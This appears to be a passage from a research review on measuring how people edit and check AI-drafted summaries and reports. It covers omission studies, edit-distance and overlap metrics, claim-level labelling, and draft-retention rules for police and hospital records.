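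This score applies to groups and is weak evidence about any one reviewer. A reviewer who missed the detail about the bridge may still answer no because of fighting nearby, and one who noticed it may answer yes because they think trucks can ford the river. A yes-or-no question may be too crude to test whether reviewers noticed a dropped caveat, so researchers can instead ask how likely it is that the tanks are still there.

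Asking reviewers what influenced them would be simpler but less reliable. *First Impressions* (2026) studied how people used AI summaries alongside user reviews, and found that the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that about 20% of participants were wrong about whether they had been shown an AI summary, though the summary's label was in small type.

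The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians complete 75 reviews of AI medical summaries, highlighting important content that was missing and then editing the text. Without help, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. When software flagged likely omissions, its flags and the clinicians' highlights together covered 79.0%. That figure includes flags the clinicians may have ignored, and their own highlights rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags.

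Even the 50.4% depends on what counts as an omission. An LLM produced the answer key, and in one of the two sets of documents it labelled nearly half of the source sentences as important and missing. No clinician would put all of those back into a summary. An experiment avoids this problem if it removes from the summary one point that experts agree is essential.

### What security analysts added to AI summaries

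*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied omissions that occurred naturally in work close to intelligence analysis. When someone breaks into a company's computers, security analysts investigate and then write a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. The study used 50 real incidents at Google and 18 Google analysts, two-thirds of whom had more than ten years' experience.

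In the first part, 15 analysts read the records of an incident and chose between two unlabeled summaries, the original by a human and one by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). The researchers sorted the analysts' reasons for their choices.

| Reason | Counted against the AI summary | Counted in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
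| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Length | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The paper's headline figures of 35% for omitted critical details and 42% for inaccuracies come from the middle column. These are percentages of comparisons, and several analysts judged each incident, so they do not show how many of the 50 summaries were faulty. The last column makes omissions look less like a special weakness of AI. Analysts praised the AI summary for its relevant details slightly more often than they faulted it for missing some, and in many cases the human summary lacked the details they praised, but the AI summaries were clearly worse on accuracy.

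The instructions to the model probably caused some of the omissions. They asked for two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates, and an analyst might well consider a technical detail critical. Summaries of malware incidents had completeness problems most often, in 62% of comparisons. In another case, the AI summary left out that there was no evidence that anyone had used an exposed key, a finding that changes how serious the incident looks.

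Seeing two summaries together also makes omissions easier to notice, because one may include a detail the other leaves out, but a reviewer at work usually has only one draft.

The second part was closer to that situation. Analysts edited 75 AI drafts and wrote other summaries from scratch, all for incidents they had not seen in the first part. They reported adding details to at least a moderate extent in 32 of the 75 drafts (43%) and correcting facts to that extent in 33 (44%). The median edit changed 27% of the text. Some analysts deleted the draft and started again, but about a quarter of the drafts changed by less than 1%. Those drafts may have been good or barely checked, and there was no answer key to show which.

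Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts 77% of the time. This is an encouraging sign of quality, but a reader can prefer a summary that still lacks something important. The people who wrote the original summaries may also have been under more time pressure.

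The analysts in the experiment had not investigated these incidents themselves. Someone who had spent two days on a case would remember more of it and might restore missing details without opening the records. Reviewers could therefore correct a smaller share of planted omissions in an experiment with unfamiliar material than they would at work. The model dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models omit details.

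### Summaries that drop the limits of a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original papers and abstracts. In one example, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, compared with a placebo. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the period and the comparison.

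The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without giving a quantity, moved a result into the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. Between 46 and 93 of the summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did, depending on the model and the instructions. The widely quoted range of 26% to 73% is the increase over the original 20, in percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude models, the change ranged from one fewer to 20 more.

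Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Across the models tested on full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles.

These counts mix serious omissions with slight ones. Changing "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them counts as broadening but would mislead few doctors. A planted-omission test should remove limits that could change a decision, such as the 26 weeks.

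The models from that study are now old. A newer experiment, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how people read such sentences. It asked 432 people to rate research conclusions in different wordings, such as "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems or a version with "might". Laypeople judged the unqualified statements to apply more widely, and to be more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings, but they only rated sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how often they leave out a finding's limits when they summarise.

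Expert reviewers may not notice when a summary leaves out something its intended readers need. A specialist may read "the drug improves blood sugar" as a claim about one trial and see nothing missing, while a minister reads it as a claim about everyone with diabetes. Researchers can test for this by giving the finished summaries to people like the intended readers and scoring their judgements.

Caveats may also be disappearing from published work. *SciZoom* (2026) found that cautious wording in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began using LLMs, while assertive wording stayed stable. Researchers may be accepting AI text without restoring missing caveats, but their writing habits could have changed for other reasons.

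### What mammogram readers miss when the AI marks nothing

None of those studies of scientific writing removed a point and tested whether a reviewer noticed. An experiment on breast-cancer screening came closer, though it used images instead of text. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark correctly.

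On those 14 cases, the median share of cancers that readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. In research on automation bias, such misses are called omission errors. The readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI, 0.44 against 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI did not highlight the right area.

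Every reader worked without the AI first, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. On normal images that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes would also appear if readers had become more reluctant to report cancer in the second round. The eye-tracking data suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because viewing behaviour changed only where the AI was wrong. The study was also small and used one company's software. Its test set was chosen for the experiment, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in it.

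The result shows that experienced professionals can miss something in plain view when an AI tool fails to point it out, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often reviewers catch omissions in text. A mammogram reader has the whole source on the screen and knows to look for cancer, while someone reviewing a summary may never open the source file and doesn't know what kind of fact is missing. Both differences could make omissions in text harder to catch. But an analyst who has read hundreds of situation reports may expect a line about the roads and look for it if it's missing.

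## How edits and retained text are recorded and measured

Edit records can cover everyday drafts as well as drafts with planted errors, as long as the software saves both the exact draft the person saw and the text they submitted.

Saving the exact draft can be hard because people often ask for more than one. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that investigates security alerts at a university and drafts a report on each. Analysts worked on 14 of the 108 alerts in more than one conversation with the system. The researchers compared each final report with the draft from the main conversation, so text an analyst took from another conversation could look like the analyst's own.

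| What the software saves | What researchers can learn | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The final text only | How the finished report reads | Which words the AI supplied |
| The AI draft and the final text | Which words survived, changed or disappeared | When each change happened, and who made it |
| Versions in between | Roughly when a passage changed, and text that someone added and later cut | What happened between two saves |
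| Every keystroke and paste | Typing, deleting, pausing and the size of pasted blocks | Where pasted text came from, unless the software logs that too |
| An author label on each passage | Whether a person, the AI or another document supplied it | Whether anyone checked it |

A pasted paragraph might come from the AI, the source file or an old report by the same analyst. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) used separate labels for code that students pasted from the AI chat, from the web and from their own project, for autocomplete suggestions they accepted, and for code they typed. Another label covered changing or deleting a suggestion soon after accepting it, which the finished program would not show.

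Author labels can still be wrong. If a person reads an AI sentence in one window and retypes it in another, the software will record it as the person's own. Researchers also need a rule for labeling sentences that the AI began and a person finished.

### Measuring one edited sentence

Suppose that in the source file for the situation report, officials report about 40 trucks crossing the border on Monday. The AI draft gets the number wrong and overstates how certain the officials were. A reviewer then edits the sentence.

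- Draft: Officials confirmed that 60 trucks crossed the border on Monday.
- Final: Officials reported that about 40 trucks crossed the border.

Counted in words and ignoring punctuation, the edit distance is 5. The reviewer replaces "confirmed" with "reported" and "60" with "40", inserts "about", and deletes "on" and "Monday". Long texts can collect more edits than short ones, so researchers usually normalise the distance, for example by dividing it by the length of the longer text:

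$$\text{normalised edit distance} = \frac{5}{10} = 0.5$$

The measured size of an edit depends on whether it is counted in words or characters. If the reviewer had changed only the number, the edit would be one word in ten, or 10%, but one character in 64, or less than 2%.

The same sentence gives quite different results on other measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion share | 4 of the draft's 10 words are gone | 40% |
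| Insertion share | 3 of the final text's 9 words are new | 33% |
| Retained text | 6 of the draft's 10 words survive | 60% |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6 of the final text's 9 words are in the draft | 67% |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 3 of the final text's 8 word pairs are in the draft | 38% |
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words, combined | 0.29 |

The deletion and insertion shares count each substitution as one deletion and one insertion. BLEU and ROUGE are measures of word overlap that researchers developed to score machine translations and automatic summaries. BLEU starts from the machine's text and asks how much of it also appears in a human reference, while ROUGE recall starts from the human text. To measure editing, researchers treat the AI draft as the machine's text and the final version as the reference. BLEU is then

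$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{3}{9} \times \frac{2}{8} \times \frac{1}{7}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.29$$

The four fractions are the shares of the draft's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word runs that survive. BLEU also has a penalty for machine texts shorter than the reference, which does not apply here. The BLEU score is much lower than the 60% of words retained because each edit breaks up several runs. A method that counted only ten-word runs would give a score of zero.

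The share of drafts left unedited is a simpler measure, but researchers have to decide what counts as "unedited". Banstola and colleagues judged that analysts had used the AI's text verbatim in 35 of the 108 reports (32%). Some of these reports left out an opening line in which the AI announced that it would now write the report, and some added captions to screenshots. Counting only files identical to their drafts would have excluded those reports.

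None of these measures looks at meaning. One way to measure semantic change is to have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. If $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the score

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, used this score to follow a climate report through its successive versions. The score for the sentence about the trucks would depend on the model, but it would probably be high, because both versions describe trucks crossing a border. Embeddings cope well with rewording, but they may hardly register a changed number.

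### How moved and reworded text misleads

The next table starts from the same draft sentence and follows only the false number, 60. The retained words are counted in any order.

| Edited sentence | Edit distance, as a share of the draft | Draft words retained | False number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials confirmed that 40 trucks crossed the border on Monday. | 10% | 90% | Corrected |
| On Monday officials confirmed that 60 trucks crossed the border. | 40% | 100% | Kept |
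| Authorities verified that 60 lorries crossed the frontier on Monday. | 40% | 60% | Kept |

Only the smallest edit corrects the number. Moving the date adds two deletions and two insertions to the edit distance, although the facts are the same. The move doesn't affect word overlap, but the synonyms in the last sentence count as new material.

A planted error can also be in the word order. In an earlier example, the planted version said "The militia advanced after the army withdrew", when the army withdrew after the militia advanced. A reviewer who corrects this uses the same seven words, so the single-word overlap is 100%, as if the reviewer had changed nothing. The edit distance is four words out of seven, or 57%, but moving a date can also produce a large distance.

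### Earlier uses in translation, programming and consulting

In 2006 Matthew Snover and colleagues proposed the translation edit rate, a measure for machine translation that counts moving a whole run of words as one edit and divides the number of edits by the length of the reference translation. Moving "on Monday" to the front is then one edit in ten words, or 10% instead of 40%. Correcting the order of the two armies' movements takes two moves, or 29% instead of 57%.

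In one version of the method, an editor makes the fewest changes needed to give a machine translation the right meaning in fluent language. The number of edits then gives some indication of how bad the translation was. Someone editing a situation report has no such instruction and may rewrite good sentences, so the number of edits is a much weaker indication of errors.

A programmer can accept a code suggestion from GitHub Copilot with one key and delete it a moment later. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) checked whether accepted suggestions were still there after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counted a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance was below 33%, reasoning that a long suggestion can be useful even if it needs a few fixes. This threshold is sensible for measuring productivity, but it would also count a report sentence as mostly unchanged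 if someone had corrected 60 to 40.

Developers still use measures of this kind. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports one called ARC, measured at 30 seconds and 5 minutes. In one experiment, removing a 200-millisecond delay made suggestions appear about 9% sooner but had no detectable effect on ARC at either point. The natural time to check a report is when the reviewer submits it, and again if a supervisor edits it afterwards.

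Researchers who tested GPT-4 with management consultants in 2023 estimated how much of GPT-4's text the consultants kept by comparing their submissions with its output. They called this measure "retainment". The score is the same whether the retained text was right or wrong.

### What counts as a high score

Two texts about the same events will share words even if neither writer has seen the other's work. Banstola and colleagues compared AI drafts and final reports with a similarity score that ignores word order. Reports written without using the AI's text still had a median score of 51.3%, because they contained the same network addresses, computer names and alert names as the drafts. Verbatim reports had a median of 99.6%. A score of 75% is therefore about halfway between the typical scores for a report written from scratch and a copied one. Only ten reports were written from scratch, and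 their scores varied widely, so 51.3% is a rough baseline.

Standard wording causes a similar problem. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who filled in a customer's form starting from AI-written answers. The completed form shared 26% of its ten-word runs with the blank one, because both contained the customer's questions and instructions. With that material removed, 20.5% of the text in the professional's answers matched the AI's text, and 7.9% of the AI's text appeared in the answers. These figures describe the same reuse but differ because the AI wrote about 2.6 times as much as the professional submitted.

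The quality of the draft also affects the score. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied volunteers who edited audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. The volunteers kept 93% of the text from one AI system and 67% from a weaker one. If two offices each used a different one of these systems, someone comparing their scores might wrongly conclude that one office had much more careful editors.

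Edit size can indicate effort. Across both systems, the time volunteers took had a correlation of 0.68 with normalised edit distance and 0.71 with the researchers' own score for human contribution. However, time spent editing isn't evidence that someone checked the facts.

People may also edit AI text lightly for reasons other than trust in AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited abstracts without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Their edits to the AI abstracts were about 63 characters smaller on average than their edits to the human-written ones. Unless many of them guessed the source, the writing itself led them to change less.

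These problems matter in medicine because studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly measure edit distance and message length, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

### Matching sentences by meaning

Buck and colleagues tried to get beyond word counts by matching whole sentences. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini to write a report on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. Gemini then matched each sentence in the assistant's draft with any sentence in the final report that expressed the same theme. One of the researchers checked every match and found no mistakes. They calculated two scores:

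$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{draft sentences with a match in the final report}}{\text{all draft sentences}} = \frac{123}{131} = 93.9\%$$

$$\text{intervention} = 1 - \frac{\text{final sentences with a match in the draft}}{\text{all final sentences}} = 1 - \frac{120}{288} = 58.3\%$$

The scores are compatible because the final report had more than twice as many sentences as the draft. The scientists kept nearly all the AI's topics and added many more.

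However, a sentence can share a theme with the draft and still disagree with it. The draft recommended refining a set of statistical warning signals. The final report recommended moving beyond them because they are prone to false positives, but the sentence still counted as retained. The scientists also contradicted the draft's statement that there was full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and lowered its confidence that humans were the cause from medium to low. Those were the two most consequential corrections in the report, and readers could not detect them from the retention score of 93.9%.

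Buck and colleagues describe the intervention score of 58.3% as the scientists' contribution, but it includes everything that was not in the AI's draft, whoever wrote it. The scientists often asked the assistant to make changes, and about 80% of all revisions were AI-generated. By Gemini's rough estimate, AI supplied 25% of the content of the revisions. The score can also understate the scientists' contribution, because the assistant had expanded its draft from an outline they had already edited, so some of the "retained" ideas were theirs. Separating the scientists' contribution from the AI's would require a record of who supplied each passage from the first outline onwards.

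### Labelling each claim

Claim-level alignment compares smaller pieces of text and applies a stricter test. Researchers first divide the draft and the final text into claims, since one sentence may contain several. They then match the claims across the two texts and label what happened to each one, such as "kept". Finally, they check each claim against the source, because a kept claim may be right or wrong.

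The sentence about the trucks shows how this works.

| Claim in the draft | Claim in the final text | Label | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks crossed the border. | The same | Kept | None, because it was true |
| There were 60 of them. | There were about 40. | Corrected | Removes an error |
| Officials confirmed it. | Officials reported it. | Weakened | Removes an error |
| It happened on Monday. | Missing | Deleted | Removes a true detail |

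If the reviewer had also written that the trucks carried fuel, that claim would get the label "added", and researchers would check it the same way.

Researchers need to decide in advance how to count some edits. A reviewer who changes "60 trucks" to "dozens of trucks" makes the claim vague enough to be true but doesn't give the right number. Researchers might count that as a correction if the exact number doesn't matter to the reader. They also need a rule for deleted false claims, because reviewers delete some of them without noticing they are false.

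The labels give a very different picture of the two reviewers in the running example from the amount of text they changed.

| Invented example | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text changed | 10% | 40% |
| True claims kept | 15 | 16 |
| False claims kept | 2 | 4 |
| False claims corrected | 2 | 0 |
| True claims made false | 1 | 0 |
| Claims weakened, deleted or added | 0 | 0 |

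All of B's editing was rewording, which the labels show and edit distance does not.

An organisation that judged reviewers by how much they edit would favour Reviewer B, who fixed nothing, over Reviewer A. Axon offers police departments an optional setting in Draft One, its tool for drafting police reports, that requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they can submit. Moving words counts as changing them, so officers in a hurry could meet the requirement by reordering a few sentences. Reviewer B would pass even at the 40% setting, while the software would stop Reviewer A at any setting above 10%.

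Banstola and colleagues used a similar method, but they labelled whole reports. They recorded separately whether each analyst kept the AI's text, its verdict on the alert and its recommended action. Analysts kept at least some of the text in 98 of the 108 reports, but they agreed with the verdict in only 72 and kept the recommended action in 74. They removed it in the other 34, which could completely change what happened next. The median similarity score was 94.2% for those 34 reports and 97.2% for the 74 that kept the recommended action, so the difference would barely have shown in the score alone.

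In 26 reports, analysts removed the AI's statement that it was uncertain. Claim-level studies therefore need a label for claims that reviewers strengthen as well as one for claims they weaken. Strengthening a claim can be justified, as many of the alerts that made the AI uncertain came from students running their own network tools, which the analysts knew was ordinary at a university. But removing a "possibly" from an intelligence report without such knowledge would add an error that wasn't in the draft.

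Labelling takes time and judgement. Two researchers worked out their definitions on 30 alerts, then labelled the remaining 78 separately and agreed on 99.2% of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions (Cohen's kappa 0.965). Agreement would probably be lower for individual claims, because people can disagree about where one claim ends and whether a new verb changes its meaning. An AI model can suggest matches and labels, but people need to check a sample, especially of the claims it marks as kept.

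### Which drafts organisations must keep

All of these comparisons require a saved copy of the draft. When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the software stored no drafts, and its logs showed little more than when an officer had requested one and signed an acknowledgement. A product manager at Axon said this was "by design", because stored drafts would create more "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a finished report contained a false statement, no record showed whether the officer or the AI had written it.

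California's governor signed SB 524 into law on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025). Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, police departments must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to produce the draft. The report must name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must confirm with a signature that the facts are correct.

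An earlier version of the California Legislature's bill would have made departments keep every draft. The final law requires them to keep only the first, which is enough to measure retained text and to label claims. An auditor could see that the number of trucks had changed from 60 to 40, but not when it changed or whether a supervisor changed it.

EFF supported the law because the first draft would let judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. Draft One's first draft separates the two less clearly, because officers can type or dictate extra details before the AI writes anything. Axon does not store those notes, so a false statement in the AI's draft may have come from the officer. Officers can also ask for a longer or shorter version before they start editing, so the first draft in the legal sense may differ from the one they edited.

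Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft, but it is off by default and saves none of the edited versions. Departments can also have the software delete each draft along with the recordings it was based on. This would break California law if the recordings expired before the report did, and Axon's guide warns departments not to use this setting when they have to keep reports longer than the recordings.

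CNA (2026), an American research organisation, compared laws on police use of AI in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and listed draft retention and audit trails only for California. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* calls for the author to have read and reviewed the report for accuracy. A signed statement confirming this makes someone responsible for the report, but it doesn't give researchers a draft to compare with the finished version.

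Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* that there are no established standards for audit trails for clinical notes written by AI scribes. The doctor who signs a note is responsible for it. But if the hospital keeps only the signed note, a symptom the AI invented and the doctor overlooked looks the same as one the doctor typed. Biro and colleagues also recommend tracking which version of the model a hospital is using, because vendors update their products often. Without that information, a fall in editing could mean that the drafts had improved or that doctors had stopped reading them carefully.

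To support claim-level alignment, a record would need to include the draft, the signed note, the model version and the recording or transcript of the consultation. The recording or transcript is the most sensitive of these, but without it nobody can tell whether an edit corrected an error or introduced one.

### Privacy and the effect of being watched

Edit records can reveal more than finished documents. If an analyst types an informant's name by mistake and deletes it a second later, a keystroke log will still contain the name. The same log shows how fast each person types and how long they pause, which a manager could use to judge staff. Saving only the draft and the final text avoids most of these problems and is enough for every measure in this section except those that depend on time or authorship.

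Removing personal details from edit records protects people but also removes evidence of some errors. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares AI drafts with the reports that officers submit and summarises the edits. A second pass replaces names, dates and addresses with general labels. Axon says that none of its employees look at the data, and police agencies can withdraw, although the company keeps the anonymised findings indefinitely. The summaries can show that officers often add physical evidence or court dates. But if an officer corrects a suspect's name, both versions become "[NAME]", so the analysis misses one of the most serious errors a police report can contain.

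A better arrangement for research on reliance is for the organisation's own staff, who already have access to the full text, to label the claims and release only the counts. Outside researchers would learn, for example, that a reviewer kept two false claims and corrected two, without seeing any of the four. They would still need a code for each reviewer to account for differences between people.

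There is little direct evidence on how people edit AI drafts when they know someone will examine their changes. They may check more carefully, or they may reword sentences to look busy. The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study had agreed to take part, and two of the researchers worked shifts alongside them, but they still filed about a third of the drafts unchanged. The study had no unobserved group, so it can't show whether they would have edited even less in private.

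To test whether scrutiny changes how people edit, researchers could tell everyone that the software saves their edits, then randomly choose whose edits a supervisor will review individually. This would avoid recording people secretly, which would be hard to justify. Researchers could then use the claim labels to see what kind of editing the extra scrutiny produced. If the reviewed group changed more text but corrected no more errors, the scrutiny would only have made them look more careful.

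## What edit records from hospitals and intelligence analysis show

A reviewer may change little in a draft because it was good or because they didn't check it carefully enough to find its errors, and even a complete edit record is not enough to tell which. Researchers who build drafting tools have often preferred the first explanation, though their own data sometimes point to the second.

### Situation reports edited by one analyst

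*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports from news articles, mainly about the war in Ukraine. SmartBook groups the articles into events and writes questions about each event. It then selects the five passages that best answer each question and has an LLM summarise them with citations. The paper names GPT-4 as the summariser when it describes the system and GPT-3.5 when it compares the summaries with those of other tools, but it doesn't say which model wrote the summaries in the editing study.

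In that study, one expert intelligence analyst edited 94 randomly chosen summaries until they met professional standards.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries left unedited | 15% |
| Text inserted | 49.6% |
| Text deleted | 2.3% |
| Edit distance, in characters | 34.4% |
| BLEU | 59.0% |
| ROUGE-L (words shared in the same order) | 74.1% |

Gangi Reddy and colleagues conclude from the overlap scores that experts may not need to revise the drafts extensively. They also take the low deletion rate as a sign that SmartBook gives analysts a valuable starting point.

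The figures are consistent if the insertions and deletions are percentages of the original draft. A 100-character draft would lose about 2 characters, gain about 50 and end up about 147 characters long. Dividing the 52 changes by 147 gives 35%, close to the reported edit distance, so nearly all the editing was addition. The additions also explain most of the gap between the BLEU score and 100%. BLEU penalizes short drafts, so a draft two-thirds as long as the final text can score at most about 62%.

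In one example, the analyst kept both sentences of a summary about Russia's use of "kamikaze" drones and added four more. The new sentences explained the drones' name, their low price and their range, and mentioned speculation that Moscow was running low on long-range missiles.

The analyst also sorted the summaries' errors into categories, this time with the question and the selected passages at hand. More than half of the summaries were incomplete, 18.6% contained inaccurate information and 14.6% irrelevant information.

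It is unclear what these are percentages of. According to the paper, the analyst categorised errors in "the remaining summaries", which would mean the 80 that needed edits. But no whole number of summaries out of either 80 or 94 comes to 18.6%. The figures may be shares of all the errors the analyst listed, or come from a different sample. If they are roughly right as shares of summaries, about 15 to 17 summaries contained something inaccurate. The paper gives no error count for the 14 summaries the analyst left alone, although it presents them as proof that SmartBook can sometimes produce acceptable reports without human help.

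The low deletion rate is weak evidence of quality. Reviewers fix the most common fault, an incomplete summary, by adding text, and correcting a wrong number may change only one or two characters. Irrelevant text is the fault that should lead to deletions. A standard SmartBook summary has four to six sentences. If 14.6% of the summaries had one irrelevant sentence out of five, removing those sentences would delete 2.9% of all the text, which is more than the analyst deleted in total. Either the irrelevant passages were shorter than a sentence, or the analyst left some of them in. The paper doesn't report whether each error was gone from the edited version.

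An automated check of the citations gives another reason for doubt. Almost every sentence had a citation, but the checking model judged that the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of sentences, and the analyst deleted just 2.3% of the text. Some of the other sentences may be true but have the wrong citation, and the checking model also makes mistakes.

Gangi Reddy and colleagues call a summary incomplete when it leaves out important information that was in the selected passages. The model therefore had the information, which makes it hard to accept their suggestion that the incomplete summaries can be seen positively, as the work of a cautious system that doesn't go beyond limited data.

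Interviews with ten analysts who tried SmartBook show how people could come to edit drafts less even if the drafts don't improve. The analysts scrutinised SmartBook's sources and claims at first, but checked sources less as they got used to the system. Checking less is reasonable if the system is reliable, and eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate.

The study also had only one editor and no human-written drafts for comparison. An analyst who likes to give background might add just as much to a colleague's summary. The results support the modest claim that this analyst found the drafts worth building on.

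### Hospital summaries at NYU

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital courses written by clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York with ones generated by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. The study used both versions for each of 100 general-medicine admissions from December 2023, all lasting four to eight days.

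Ten residents (doctors still in training) edited the two kinds of summary in random order without knowing who had written them. Their task was to make each one complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (fabricated or mistaken content). They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and then three minutes to edit a summary.

The blinding matters because a resident might hesitate to rewrite a colleague's work, or might trust or distrust a text labelled as AI. Without labels, differences in editing should come from the texts themselves. The blinding was probably imperfect, because the AI summaries were all of similar length while the doctors' varied widely. Small and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have recognised the AI's writing.

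| Average per summary | AI version | Doctors' version |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Character edits | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Change in meaning, measured with embeddings | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Small and colleagues conclude that the AI versions were closer to the quality standard, but length explains part of the gap in the percentage of text edited. The AI versions were about 25% longer, and the number of character edits did not differ statistically significantly. A resident who makes about the same number of changes in three minutes edits a smaller percentage of the longer text.

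Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing who had written the originals. Two of them rated each pair, for 200 ratings in total. On fabricated content, they saw no difference in 64.5% of ratings, preferred the doctors' version in 26% and the AI version in 9.5%. When they preferred the doctors' version, they usually called it only slightly better. They also rated the AI versions as more complete. The AI versions, which the residents had edited less, therefore ended up with more fabricated content.

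This doesn't prove that the residents checked the AI text less carefully, because the attending physicians never rated the unedited drafts. Suppose the AI drafts contained ten fabricated details and the doctors' drafts contained four. If the residents removed half of each, five and two would remain, even though they had checked both equally well. The same numbers would remain if both sets had started with six and the residents had removed one from the AI drafts and four from the doctors'.

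The AI drafts probably contained more confabulations to begin with. In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) note that other recent research also found more confabulations in AI summaries. They cite *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which compared AI and physician summaries for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. If the AI drafts did contain more errors, they needed more factual correction, yet the residents edited them less. On either explanation, light editing was a poor guide to accuracy.

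The time limit probably contributed. Reading the average AI version takes more than a minute at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, which leaves less than two minutes for checking and rewriting. Subramanian and Rosner add that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not have been enough to catch subtle errors. The same limits applied to the doctors' versions, so they can't explain the whole difference. But the limits may have hurt the AI versions more, because a resident can spot a muddled sentence by reading it but has to search the record to find out that a fluent one is false.

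Some of the errors arose because the models of the time couldn't process a whole patient record at once. The tool summarised individual notes and then summarised the summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. This workaround is no longer necessary. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes of the extra errors, along with the instructions to the model and the design of the study.

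NYU later worked with Epic, which makes the record software, to link each fact in a draft to the clinical note it came from. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the links as a safeguard that lets clinicians verify facts quickly, and reports plans for a randomised trial to measure note quality and time spent on notes. Links should make checking easier, but clinicians still have to follow them. SmartBook's summaries also had links, but the linked passages often didn't support the sentences that cited them.

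### Drafts that clinicians chose to use

The NYU residents had to edit every summary. In everyday work, clinicians can ignore a draft, so the edit record covers only the drafts they thought worth using. If they discard the bad ones, their light editing of the rest is partly a result of choosing well.

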